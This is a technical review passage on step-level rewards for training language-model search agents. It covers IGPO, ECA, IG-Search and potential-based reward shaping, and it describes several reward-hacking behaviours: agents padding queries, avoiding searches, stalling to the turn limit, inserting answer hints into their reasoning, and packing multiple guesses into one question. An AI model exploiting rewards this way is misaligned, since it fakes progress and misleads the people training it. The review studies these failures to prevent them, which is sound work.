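Many step scorers are *process reward models*, which judge whether each step of a solution is correct. Human labels for them are expensive. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) replaced these labels with repeated checking. A 32-billion-parameter model checked every step of each mathematical solution 16 times, and the majority verdict became the label. The researchers labelled 788 steps from 75 solutions by hand to compare. The majority verdict matched the hand label on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check. If mistakes were independent, 89% agreement would mean that about three in ten of those solutions had every step labelled correctly.

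The researchers then trained a 14-billion-parameter scorer on the majority labels and tested it on ProcessBench, where a scorer must find the first wrong step in a solution or determine that there is none. Its F1 score, which here combines accuracy on correct and on flawed solutions, was 67.5 out of 100. Training on single checks gave 63.9, and GPT-4o used as a judge scored 61.9. Letting the checking model see the reference answer gave 66.4, slightly worse than majority voting without it. Rahman and colleagues explain that when it could see the answer, the checker tended to approve flawed steps if the final answer was right and reject sound ones if it was wrong.

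ProcessBench partly tested the scorer on unfamiliar material, because its solutions came from 12 models, while the training solutions all came from one. But none of the 12 had been trained to earn a high score from this scorer, so the test did not include the kind of unfamiliar solutions that reinforcement learning produces.

Accuracy on the benchmark also did not predict which scorer made the better reward. A second version, which wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, had a lower F1 of 65.7. The researchers used each scorer's final verdict as the reward for training a 7-billion-parameter model. The model trained with the second version averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for the model trained with the higher-F1 scorer and 43.9% for the model trained on the true answers.

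A step's correctness is also different from its effect on the chance of success. A process reward model can rightly label a restatement of the bridge question as correct, even though the restatement has a step gain of zero.

For step gains, the scorer has to output a calibrated probability, and an F1 score does not measure calibration. Even perfect calibration is not enough. Suppose half the questions in a training set are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. A model that predicts success from the question type alone is well calibrated and separates successes from failures well, but every step gain before the final answer is zero. This may partly explain why Gao and colleagues' value network, which did predict success, picked the better of two actions only 57% of the time.

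### IGPO: the policy as its own scorer

The best-known method that relies on the policy's own probability is information gain-based policy optimisation (IGPO), by Wang et al. After each search, IGPO appends a short sentence announcing that there is now enough information to answer, followed by the reference answer, and records the probability that the policy gives to each token of that answer. If the answer has $L$ tokens $a_1,\dots,a_L$, the question is $q$, and $o_{\le t}$ is everything in the attempt up to turn $t$, the score and the reward are

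$$\ell_t=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\ln\pi(a_j\mid q,\,o_{\le t},\,a_{<j}),\qquad r_t=\ell_t-\ell_{t-1}$$

The reward is therefore the gain in log probability per token. A gain of 0.5 on a four-token answer means the whole answer has become e² (about 7.4) times as probable.

The last turn has no information gain. Its reward is the word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1, or a negative penalty if the agent breaks the required format. Log gains can be several times larger than that, so IGPO rescales the two kinds of reward separately. For each question it samples 16 attempts and computes

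$$\tilde r_t=\frac{r_t-\mu_{\text{gain}}}{\sigma_{\text{gain}}}\quad(t<T),\qquad \tilde r_T=\frac{r_T-\mu_{\text{outcome}}}{\sigma_{\text{outcome}}}$$

where each μ and σ is the mean and standard deviation of that kind of reward across the group. Each turn's credit is its own rescaled reward plus all the later ones, with a discount factor of 1. (After this rescaling, the gains no longer telescope.)

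A single pass through the network can score the answer at every turn, so the method adds less than 0.02% to the time of a training step.

Wang et al. trained two Qwen2.5 models to answer questions with a web search tool and tested them on seven question sets. Three mostly need one fact per answer, and the other four need the agent to combine several facts. The table shows average word overlap as a percentage.

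| Reward | 3B, one fact | 3B, several facts | 3B, all | 7B, one fact | 7B, several facts | 7B, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 40.5 | 26.2 | 32.3 | 55.6 | 49.2 | 51.9 |
| Gain only | 38.5 | 31.8 | 34.6 | 53.4 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Both | 53.4 | 45.6 | 48.9 | 60.3 | 60.2 | 60.2 |

Combining the rewards helped far more than using either alone, especially for the smaller model. This is partly because the smaller model more often fails every attempt in a group, so all the attempts get the same outcome reward.

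Chen and colleagues reran IGPO on three models and found little or no benefit over outcome-only training, with average scores ranging from 1.1 points worse to 0.3 points better. They describe a version that uses plain probability gains and rescales all the rewards together, but this explains little of the difference between the two groups' results, because Wang et al.'s 7B model still averaged 58.7 with the same combination. The two groups also used different search engines and measures of accuracy, and Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method. The benefit was 8 points in one setting and almost nothing in another, which suggests that it depends heavily on the set-up, including how well the outcome-only baseline is trained.

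### When the reference answer is too narrow

One training question was "Who is the author of Childhood?", and the reference answer was Leo Tolstoy. The agent searched, found an autobiography of that title by Nathalie Sarraute, and answered with her name. The answer is valid, but the search received a gain of −0.81, meaning the average probability per token of Tolstoy's name fell by more than half.

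An outcome reward would also have marked this answer wrong, but IGPO also penalises the search, which found an author who did write a book called *Childhood*. Wang et al. found many such questions in the training data and consider them, rather than the algorithm, the main reason IGPO did worse than outcome-only training on 3.6% of test questions. But a reward that depends so heavily on one reference answer needs cleaner data than most question sets provide. The same problem would arise in the bridge question if the reference answer used the date for road traffic, because a page supporting the rail date would lower the score however good the search was.

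Because IGPO measures the chance of answering correctly *now*, it can also penalise a search that proves useful later. Another of its training questions asked for the birthday of a German noblewoman's mother. The first search returned the noblewoman's own biography and received −0.39. The second found the mother's name, for +0.45, and the third found the date, for +0.78. The first search was a sensible place to start, although Wang et al. describe it as a failure. Its own reward alone would have taught the agent to avoid it, but each turn is also credited with later gains, so the first search had a positive total of 0.84 before rescaling.

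### Does the reward resist hacking?

Wang et al. conclude from their ablation that the gain reward is "not subject to reward hacking". They argue that a badly designed reward usually makes training collapse when the outcome reward is absent, whereas the policy trained on gains alone did at least as well as the one trained on outcomes.

The ablation shows that training on gains alone did not collapse in these runs, but this doesn't rule out reward hacking. Long before a collapse, the policy can learn useless ways to collect reward while it still improves on the real task. Detecting this would require plotting the gain reward and the true accuracy over the same run and looking for a point where the reward keeps rising but accuracy stops improving. A comparison of final accuracy can't reveal such a point. Gains alone also did worse than outcomes alone on all three one-fact question sets, for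 both model sizes, which the averages hide.

In another experiment, Wang et al. took questions that both policies had answered correctly, removed the final answers, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to work out each answer from the remaining reasoning. Gemini succeeded on 92.0% of the 7B model's attempts after IGPO training and 89.0% after outcome-only training. Wang et al. interpret this as a sign of more faithful reasoning, but it is just as consistent with a policy that has learned to state its answer early in the reasoning, where Gemini could read it.

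### A scorer that changes during training

IGPO uses the policy itself as the scorer, so every update changes both. The same page can produce a large gain early in training and a small one later, because the policy has become more confident or has memorised the answer. Each gain compares two predictions from the same version of the policy, so the comparison is fair when it is made. But a rise in the average gain over training doesn't show whether the searches have improved.

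*IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also used the policy as the scorer. The average gain per search rose from about 0.15 to 0.61 nats per token over 200 updates. Some of this was real improvement, since the trained agent's searches returned pages containing the answer more often than those of rival methods did. These figures don't show how much of the rise came from the change in the scorer.

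*CIGPO* avoids this problem with its frozen copy of the starting model, which training usually keeps in memory anyway to measure how far the policy has moved. The copy's input is the question and the evidence the agent has read. In the experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model chose which documents to read, over at most three turns, before answering questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts.

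With the gain reward, word overlap rose from 0.252 before training to 0.518 after 200 updates. With outcome-only training, it peaked at 0.430 after 50 updates and then fell to zero. By update 150, every output broke the required format and received the same penalty, so the policy had no differences between attempts to learn from and could not recover. The gain reward preserved some variation between attempts, which seems to have prevented this collapse.

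It's less clear that freezing the scorer mattered. The experiment had no version with a changing scorer, and each result comes from a single run. The method compared only two attempts at a time, so there was no learning signal when both had format errors. With larger groups, outcome-only training might not have collapsed. Between updates 100 and 200, the share of answers that matched the reference exactly fell from 24.2% to 15.0%, even as word overlap improved.

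Freezing the scorer doesn't make its score a good guide to success. Correct attempts had an average total gain of 4.06 and wrong answers 2.10, but attempts that failed outright because they broke the format averaged 2.97. An agent can receive substantial reward for reading the right documents without producing a usable answer. A frozen scorer also gives the policy a fixed target, so any page or phrase that the starting model overrates will stay overrated for the whole run.

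### Hints in the agent's own reasoning

In IGPO, the scorer reads the whole attempt, including the agent's reasoning. If the agent writes that the bridges probably opened 12 years apart, the probability of "12" rises even though the agent has found nothing new.

A plain bluff doesn't pay on average, because log gains penalise overconfidence. A vaguer hint can pay, however. Suppose the scorer gives the right answer a probability of only 0.10, because it spreads its belief over many numbers. The agent then writes "either 12 or 14 years", and nine times in ten one of the two is right. If the right answer rises to 0.45 in those cases and falls to 0.01 in the others, the average gain is

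$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.45}{0.10}+0.1\,\ln\frac{0.01}{0.10}=1.12$$

without a single new page. Narrowing down the answer may be useful reasoning, but IGPO would credit it to whatever search happened to share the turn.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, remove the agent's words from the calculation. Their method, ECA, shows the scorer only the question and the documents retrieved so far, without duplicates and in a fixed order. If $\Phi(D)$ is the average log-probability per token of the reference answer given a set of documents $D$, the better of ECA's two versions credits search $k$ with

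$$\frac{\Phi(D_H)-\Phi(D_{k-1})}{cH}$$

where $D_{k-1}$ is the set before that search, $D_H$ is the set at the end, $H$ is the limit of three searches and $c$ is a constant set to 2. Rewording a thought or a query leaves this number unchanged unless it changes which documents come back.

ECA compares each attempt with others at the same question and adds the result, at a low weight, to the ordinary outcome advantage. It adds this only to the tokens the agent uses to plan and write a search, so the final answer is trained on the outcome reward alone. A search that returns nothing new can't receive a positive addition, even if a later search succeeds.

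On seven question sets, ECA raised a 7B model's exact-match rate to 42.62%, from 37.82% with ordinary GRPO. The gain for a 3B model was much smaller, from 37.19% to 38.22%. Some of the 7B gain reflects a weak baseline, because GiGPO, another step-level method, reached 41.09%. ECA also reduced repeated searches by the 3B agent. The share of its attempts that repeated an earlier query was 42.4% after GRPO training and 24.8% after ECA training.

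In groups where every attempt failed, ECA still gave a usable signal 97.8% of the time. A variant that applied the credit only to the query, and not to the reasoning before it, did so 98.0% of the time but scored 35.27%, below GRPO, so having some signal in failed groups is evidently not enough to beat GRPO. Replacing ECA's rescaling method with the usual one lowered the score of the other version of ECA by 2.04 points on the 3B model, more than twice that version's advantage over GRPO.

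Wang and colleagues did not compare document-only scoring with scoring of the full attempt, so their results do not show that hints were a serious problem or that removing them helped. ECA also does not deal with drift, because it refreshes the scorer from the policy before every batch. An agent can still influence the score through its searches, because if it puts a guess into the query, the search engine will tend to return pages that mention the guess.

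Leaving out the reasoning can also make the scorer undervalue a useful step. The answer to the bridge question is a number of years that may not appear on any page. A scorer that is given only the documents has to find two dates and subtract one from the other without writing out any working. If it can't, the third step of the example gets almost no reward, although that step doubled the chance of success. Document-only scoring suits questions whose answers appear word for word in the sources.

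### Comparing a search with random documents

Liang and colleagues changed what each score is compared with. Instead of subtracting the score from before the search, IG-Search subtracts the score that the agent would have had with irrelevant documents. It takes the attempt up to search $t$, swaps the retrieved documents and the agent's summary of them for a pair from some other question, and repeats this three times:

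$$\text{IG}_t=\ln\pi(a^*\mid C_t)-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\ln\pi(a^*\mid C_t^{(j)})$$

Here $a^*$ is the right answer, $C_t$ is the real attempt, and $C_t^{(j)}$ is a copy with random documents. Both logarithms are averages per token. The copy contains random documents because adding text can change a language model's probabilities, whatever the text contains. Comparing two attempts of similar length removes most of that effect.

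A 3B model answered 43.0% of questions correctly across seven sets when the comparison used random documents, and 40.3% when it used no documents. Leaving out the information reward also gave 40.3%. Using the least relevant results for the agent's own query gave 41.4%, probably because those results were still somewhat related to the question.

The scored text still includes the agent's summary, so it may contain hints. One variant also kept the agent's real summary in the random copies, so that any hints in it would affect both sides and largely cancel out. This variant scored 42.8%, almost the same as the main version, so hints in the summary don't seem to have affected accuracy much, at least in this set-up.

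Other kinds of reward hacking did appear in IG-Search, which adds its reward to the tokens of the search query. When every token received the full reward, the agent learned to write needlessly long queries, and accuracy fell to 40.8%. Dividing the reward by the query's length fixed this. When searches with negative scores received the full penalty, the agent learned to search less and less, and accuracy fell to 39.1%, below the result with no information reward. IG-Search therefore cuts negative scores to a tenth of their size.

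That repair can also reward noise. Suppose a useless search scores +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its average reward should be zero, but cutting negative scores to a tenth raises it to 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = +0.45. IG-Search limits this effect by ignoring all scores between −0.5 and +0.5. Its agent did not search too much, averaging 1.3 searches on one-fact questions, compared with 2.0 for a comparable method without the information reward.

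The ignored range also protects some good searches. For a question about when the Eiffel Tower was completed, the policy already gave "1889" a high probability before searching. The search returned a correct page that also mentioned 1887, which slightly lowered that probability, and the search scored −0.24. A scorer's error can therefore depend on how probable the policy found the answer before it searched, even when the page is accurate and relevant.

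### Tests to run before training

A designer can find many of these errors before the first update, starting by checking calibration separately for each step number. Suppose an outcome model predicts 0.25, 0.30 and 0.70 after the first three steps of the bridge example, where the true chances are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.60. Its average prediction is right, but it is 0.10 too low after the first step and 0.10 too high after the third, so the misspelling earns +0.05 instead of −0.05. A calibration chart that pools all steps can hide this because the early and late errors cancel.

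On questions that need several facts, Liang and colleagues found that the average gain fell from 0.91 for the first search to 0.68 for the second and 0.31 for the third. Chen and colleagues found that the first search tends to earn more just because the agent has not yet retrieved anything. When they compared each gain only with others at the same turn, their version of IGPO improved from 44.9% to 46.3% on questions that need several facts.

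When a method uses the policy as the scorer, the average log-probability per token must be converted into the probability of the whole answer before error is measured. An average of −0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.61 per token, but a four-token answer then has a probability of only 0.14. This whole-answer probability should be compared with how often the policy gives the reference answer when made to answer at that point.

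The next test is of the gains themselves. The designer picks a sample of steps, runs fresh completions before and after each one, and compares the measured gain $m$ with the predicted gain $g$. The noise in the measurements inflates the apparent error, but its size is known, so it can be subtracted:

$$\text{mean squared gain error}\approx\overline{(g-m)^2}-\overline{v_{\text{before}}+v_{\text{after}}},\qquad v=\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}$$

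where $\hat p$ is the fraction of the $n$ completions that succeed. This makes 16 completions per state useful after all. They can't measure any single gain well, but 1,000 steps together can. If the outcome model's gains are typically off by 0.10, the true squared error is 0.010 and the noise adds about 0.031. With 1,000 steps, the estimate of the first figure would be accurate to within about 0.002, at a cost of at most 32,000 completions.

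The simplest baseline for judging this error is a model that always predicts no change. In the bridge example, the first three gains have a typical size of 0.20, so an error of 0.10 would leave a useful signal. If most gains were nearer 0.05, predicting no change would be more accurate than the outcome model.

Both tests use attempts from the current policy, but training will produce attempts that are new to the outcome model and selected by its rewards. One can imitate this with little compute by sampling many possible next steps, keeping those with the highest predicted gains, and measuring the error on them alone. Selection makes even small errors larger. If 16 steps are equally good and their predictions have independent errors of about 0.10, the highest prediction will be too high by 0.18 on average. Attempts from a later checkpoint of a similar run provide a harder test, because that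 policy has had time to learn behaviour that the outcome model overrates.

A designer can also test the outcome model by hand with known tricks that should leave the true chance of success almost unchanged, such as restating the question, repeating a search, padding a query with extra words or adding a guess to the reasoning. If any of these regularly raises the predicted chance, the policy is likely to learn it during training.

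## Turning predictions into step rewards

The same outcome model can be used to train agents towards different goals, depending on how the designer turns its predictions into rewards and adds the rewards up. One method leaves the best policy unchanged even when every prediction is wrong. Several common, seemingly harmless variations on it can reward an agent for stalling, for making mistakes and then correcting them, or for adding useless steps.

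### The shaping theorem

Let Φ(s) be the potential of state $s$. In the bridge example, this would be the outcome model's prediction. For a step from $s$ to $s'$, the method adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the ordinary reward, where γ is the discount factor that the agent already uses. Ng and colleagues proved that this leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever numbers Φ gives to the states.

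The quickest proof adds up the extra rewards. Over an attempt that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, their discounted sum is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Because the new potential is multiplied by γ, the sum telescopes even with discounting. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't change where it starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

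Ng and colleagues took another route, through the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the value of action $a$ in state $s$ under the best policy. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

$$Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[R+F(s,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big)\Big]$$

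This is the Bellman equation for the shaped rewards, with $Q^*-\Phi$ in place of $Q^*$. Shaping therefore subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s, which leaves the differences between actions unchanged. If Φ were the true value of each state under the best policy, every state in the shaped problem would have a value of zero, which would make learning easy. A value estimate is therefore a natural choice of potential, and an outcome model provides such an estimate for the current policy.

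The theorem also has a converse. If the designer knows nothing about how the environment behaves, differences of potentials are the only extra rewards for transitions that are certain to preserve the best policies, according to a review by Bahrpeyma (2026), *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. The potential can also depend on what the agent believes instead of the true state of the world, an extension that *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) credits to Eck, Soh, Devlin and Kudenko. This extension matters for language agents because they can't see the user's real intention or pages they have not opened.

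*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that a learner that keeps a table of action values behaves the same whether it receives shaping rewards based on a potential Φ or starts with Φ as its first guess at the values. A wrong potential is therefore equivalent to a wrong first guess, which experience corrects. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming the same of neural networks.

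The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy, or that shaping will help. If a method credits each step with the sum of rewards from that step onwards, correct shaping changes little. With γ = 1, it only subtracts the outcome model's prediction before the step, so the misspelt search still gets credit of 1 − 0.35 = +0.65 in a successful attempt. To give the search negative credit in that attempt, the designer has to use its own gain of −0.05 and ignore later rewards. But the theorem is about complete sums, so it doesn't protect against prediction errors when single gains serve as credit.

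### How an attempt has to end

The proof needs a terminal potential of zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains this intuitively. Each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to subtract what it added. In the bridge example, the last step therefore earns 1 for the right answer plus 0 − 0.60 for the shaping, a total of 0.40, as in SCALE.

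Suppose instead that the outcome model scores the finished answer and the true outcome adds no reward. If the model gives the finished answer 0.85, the undiscounted step rewards add up to 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65, whether the answer is right or wrong. The intermediate predictions cancel, and the first prediction is the same for every attempt at the question, so the agent can increase its total reward only by finishing with an answer that the learned model scores more highly. Bahrpeyma classes this as replacing the task reward, a case the shaping theorem doesn't cover.

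Adding the true outcome to the reward doesn't fully fix this if the final prediction stays in the sum. Suppose one policy is right 60% of the time and its final predictions average 0.30, while another is right 50% of the time and its final predictions average 0.90. If we ignore the first prediction, which is the same for both, their average total rewards are 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90 and 0.50 + 0.90 = 1.40, so the less accurate policy gets more reward. Grześ showed in 2017 that nonzero final potentials can change which policy is best, as described in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023).

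Designers can easily forget to set the potential to zero when an attempt reaches its turn limit. Suppose this happens in the bridge example, and the outcome model predicts 0.60 after the third step when the true chance is only 0.30. An agent that answers will earn 0.30 × 0.80 − 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.10 on average, while one that keeps searching until the turn limit keeps 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. Not answering earns more exactly when the prediction is too high. With the potential set to zero at the limit, an agent that never answers earns −0.20, the same as for a wrong answer.

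As that last figure shows, setting the final potential to zero gives all failed attempts at a question the same total, however close they came. If every attempt in a group fails, comparing their totals brings back the advantage collapse that step rewards were supposed to prevent. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions* keeps non-zero final potentials for this reason, which gives up the guarantee but has a stronger effect on the speed of learning. A designer can keep the guarantee and still use the differences between steps, but only by relying on the accuracy of individual predictions.

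Correct shaping can give a misleading reward at the last step. *Reward Machines* (2020) gives the example of an agent that has to fetch coffee without breaking any decorations. Breaking one ends the attempt, yet the agent receives 0.9 or 1.0 for it, because the earlier potentials are negative and the terminal potential is zero. This does no harm when all the rewards in an attempt are summed, because shaping adds the same total to every attempt. Log probabilities are also always negative, so using them as potentials has the same effect. An agent that gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 receives 4.6 for ending the attempt, while one that gives it 0.5 receives 0.7. A method that credits the last step with only its own reward would therefore train the agent to end attempts when it gives the right answer a low probability.

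### The discount factor has to match

Most descriptions of step gains leave out the γ in front of the new prediction. This makes no difference if γ is 1. With γ at 0.9, the bridge example comes out as follows:

| Step | Before | After | Correct shaping plus outcome | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.35 | +0.115 | +0.15 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | −0.080 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.240 | +0.30 |
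| 4 | 0.60 | 1 (actual result) | +0.400 | +0.40 |
| Discounted total | | | 0.529 | 0.640 |

The total for correct shaping is the discounted outcome minus the first prediction, or 0.729 − 0.20. Plain differences give 0.111 more. At each of the first three steps, the plain difference exceeds the correct reward by $p_t-\gamma p_t$, where $p_t$ is the prediction after the step. The excess is therefore

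$$(1-\gamma)\big(p_1+\gamma p_2+\gamma^2p_3\big)=0.1\,(0.35+0.27+0.486)=0.111$$

The agent receives a tenth of the current prediction at every unfinished step, which rewards it for reaching high predictions early and staying there. This also reduces the penalty for delay. If the agent wastes one step before answering, the true discounted return falls by 0.073. Correct shaping gives exactly the same loss, but plain differences give a loss of only 0.029.

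This can change which policy is best. Suppose one route always reaches the right answer in two steps, but the outcome model's prediction wrongly stays at its starting value of 0.20 after the first. Another route always takes three steps, and the model predicts 0.90 after both the first and the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true returns are 0.90 and 0.81, so the short route is better. The plain differences rank the long route higher, because they total 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72 for the short route and 0.70 + 0.81 × 0.10 = 0.78 for the long one.

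The problem persists in long attempts even with a discount factor closer to 1. In the software-engineering set-up that Zhang describes, attempts average about 64 turns. With 64 turns, γ at 0.99 and a steady prediction of 0.60, the excess is 0.28, while the discounted value of a correct final result is 0.53. Putting the γ back fixes this, as does setting it to 1 everywhere, which IGPO does. A designer who chooses 1 and still wants quick answers can add an explicit penalty for each turn.

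### Paying only for rises

Designers often drop negative gains, on the reasonable view that an agent shouldn't suffer for exploring. In the bridge example with γ = 1, the rewards are then 0.15, 0, 0.30 and 0.40, and the total is 0.85 instead of 0.80. The additional 0.05 comes from the misspelling. An agent that had gone straight from 0.35 to 0.60 would have earned 0.80, so the detour was worth making. In general,

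$$\sum_t \max(g_t,0)=\sum_t g_t+\sum_t\max(-g_t,0)$$

where $g_t$ is the gain at step $t$. The first sum on the right telescopes. The second is the total of all the falls, which the agent now earns as a bonus.

An agent can collect that bonus repeatedly. If its belief in the right answer rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the log gain is ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.51. If the belief then falls back to 0.3 without a penalty, the agent can collect another 0.51 by raising it again. It might do this by alternating between unreliable and reliable pages.

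In the classic case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point. Ng and colleagues traced well-known failures like this to rewards that are not differences of potentials.

Suppose each move along a path gives a reward of −1, and the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. Moving one place forward and one back gives a total of 2 − 1 = +1, and the agent can repeat this indefinitely. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 with each place towards the goal, the backward move also loses 3, so the two moves give 2 − 4 = −2, the same total as without shaping.

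With a potential, some moves around a loop can still earn a positive reward, but the whole loop earns no more than it would in the original task.

### Clipping and averaging

Another common precaution is to limit the size of each reward, since one large gain can dominate an update. With a limit of 0.20 in either direction, the third and fourth steps of the bridge example earn 0.20 each instead of 0.30 and 0.40, and the total drops from 0.80 to 0.50. An agent that found the answer in a single step would get only 0.20, so splitting the same progress into small steps earns more reward.

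Clipping also shrinks the penalty for failure. If the agent reaches a prediction of 0.60 and then answers wrongly, the last step earns −0.20 instead of −0.60, so the failed attempt ends with a total of +0.10. The agent can also gain reward by repeating a loop, even though the limit is the same in both directions. If the prediction climbs from 0.20 to 0.80 in three equal steps and drops back in one, each loop earns 0.60 − 0.20 = +0.40.

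If the outcome model's predictions lie between 0 and 1, there is little reason to clip the gains, because none can exceed 1. Gains in log probability have no such limit, but a designer who needs to control their size can multiply them all by one small constant, and they will still telescope. Setting a minimum probability before taking the logarithm also works, because each state still has a single potential.

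GRPO and its relatives subtract a group average, which creates a different problem when a method applies it to each gain and then adds the gains up. If μ is the average gain over all steps in the group and an attempt has $T$ steps, its undiscounted total becomes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(g_t-\mu)=p_T-p_0-\mu T$$

Here $p_T$ is the final result. Each additional turn now subtracts μ from the total reward. If the average gain is 0.10, a turn that leaves the prediction unchanged gets a reward of −0.10, so the agent has a reason to stop early even when one more search would help a little. On a hard question, where predictions mostly fall, μ might be −0.05. The same turn then gets a reward of 0.05, so the agent has a reason to keep searching when it is making no progress.

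Subtracting the group's average total from each attempt's total avoids this, since the deduction no longer depends on the number of turns. Dividing all the rewards for a question by one number is also safe for that question, though it changes how much the question counts relative to others. But IGPO scales gains and outcomes separately, so the last prediction and the true result no longer cancel.

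### When the scorer changes during training

The theorem of 1999 assumed that potentials stay fixed. Outcome models usually keep learning, and some methods use the policy itself as the scorer. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed that this does no harm as long as each potential enters the sum as it stood when the agent visited the state. The extra reward is

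$$F=\gamma\,\Phi(s',t')-\Phi(s,t)$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are the times at which the agent arrived in the two states. The intermediate terms cancel as before, and only the potential of the first state, at the time the attempt began, is left over. The end of the attempt still needs a potential of zero, or at least one that the agent's last action can't affect.

In practice, this means storing each prediction and subtracting the stored value at the next step. Suppose the scorer predicts 0.30 after the misspelt search, and an update then raises this to 0.40. If the training code recalculates the earlier prediction, the third step earns 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 instead of 0.30, and the attempt's total reward ends up 0.10 too low. If the update had lowered the prediction to 0.20, the total would have been 0.10 too high.

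Devlin and Kudenko tested the result on a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. The agent received a reward of −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. Whenever the agent entered a square, the program gave that square a new random potential between 0 and 50, so the potentials never settled. In a second version, squares farther from the goal tended to get higher potentials, which encouraged the agent to move away from the goal. In 100 repetitions of 1,000 attempts each, agents in both versions still learned the 41-step route, though more slowly than agents without shaping. Before this, researchers had generally assumed that the shaping rewards had to settle before the agent's behaviour could.

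A second experiment shows how much shaping can affect what agents learn, even when it doesn't change their goals. Two agents earned 10 if they coordinated and lost 10 if they tried and failed, or they could take a safe option worth 5. Without shaping, they learned the best joint behaviour less than 10% of the time. With random potentials they learned it more often, apparently because they explored differently. They never settled on the behaviour that incurred the penalty, even when the potentials favoured it. Both experiments were tiny, and the agents could visit every state many times. A language model sees only a tiny fraction of the possible conversations, so a misleading potential could slow its learning for an entire training run.

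Most of the language-model methods score a whole attempt with one version of the scorer, so the potential is fixed within each attempt. Comparing attempts scored by different versions causes problems. If an old version gives the bridge question a starting prediction of 0.20 and a newer one gives it 0.35, two equally correct attempts total 0.80 and 0.65, and the one scored by the old version looks better by 0.15. Bahrpeyma points out that stored experience can have been scored by a different version from the one in use. Grouping attempts by scorer version, or adding the starting prediction back to each total, removes the difference.

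### ΔBelief-RL: a success with positive-only rewards

In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) trained agents with a reward that the theorem gives reason to avoid, and it worked better than the alternatives they tried. They used their method, ΔBelief-RL, to train a language model to play Twenty Questions. The agent asks up to 20 yes-or-no questions about a secret word, a second model answers them, and the agent wins if it mentions the word in a question.

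After each answer, the method measures the probability $b_t$ that the agent gives to the secret word. The reward for a turn is

$$r_t = r_{\text{outcome}}+\lambda\,\max\!\big(\ln b_t-\ln b_{t-1},\,0\big)+r_{\text{penalty}}$$

Every turn of a winning game gets an outcome reward of 2. The penalties are 0.05 for each turn, 1 for a repeated question and 5 for an invalid one. The weight λ was 0.1 in the main experiments. The method plays 16 games for each word, compares each turn's reward with the rewards at the same turn of the other games, and divides the difference by their spread. It doesn't add later gains to a turn's credit.

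The agents were Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which had first learned to imitate successful games by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Reinforcement learning then used 1,000 words. The table shows how often the agents won on words they had not seen in training:

| Training | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 9.97% | 13.34% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward and penalties (StarPO) | 16.54% | 24.36% |
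| Imitation, then ΔBelief-RL | 24.80% | 33.72% |

Elsewhere in the paper, Auzina and colleagues give the last figure as 35.65%, which would make the improvement slightly larger. DeepSeek-V3.2, with about 670 billion parameters and no training on the game, won 14.35% of the time. The 4B agent kept its advantage over StarPO on other tasks, leading by 12.6 percentage points in a city-guessing game and by 28.5 in solving murder mysteries.

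Some of the skill in Twenty Questions came from a loose rule. Any mention of the secret word ended the game, so the agents learned to pack several guesses into one question. One game ended when the 4B agent asked whether the fruit was "a honeycrisp apple, or a McIntosh apple, or a cider apple". StarPO trained under the same rule, so the comparison is fair in that respect, and automatic checks in the city game ruled out multiple guesses. But the methods also differ in how they assign credit. StarPO gives one credit to the whole game and ΔBelief-RL gives one to each turn, so the belief reward may not account for the whole gap.

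Training collapsed when the weight λ was 0.5 or more, while 0.05 was stable and 0.1 gave the best results. The weight mattered this much because the raw log gains ranged from about −22 to +24. The largest gain produces a reward of 2.4 at a weight of 0.1, already more than the reward for winning the game, and 12 at a weight of 0.5.

Auzina and colleagues compared five ways of treating the gains. Keeping only the positive gains was the most stable and gave the best results, and a version that also rescaled them to a fixed range came close. Using the raw gains did noticeably worse, as did measuring gains against a lagged copy of the policy. Both produced very large updates, often negative, which could overwhelm the outcome reward. Passing the gains through a tanh function, which flattens values much beyond 1 in either direction, removed too much of the difference between good and very good questions.

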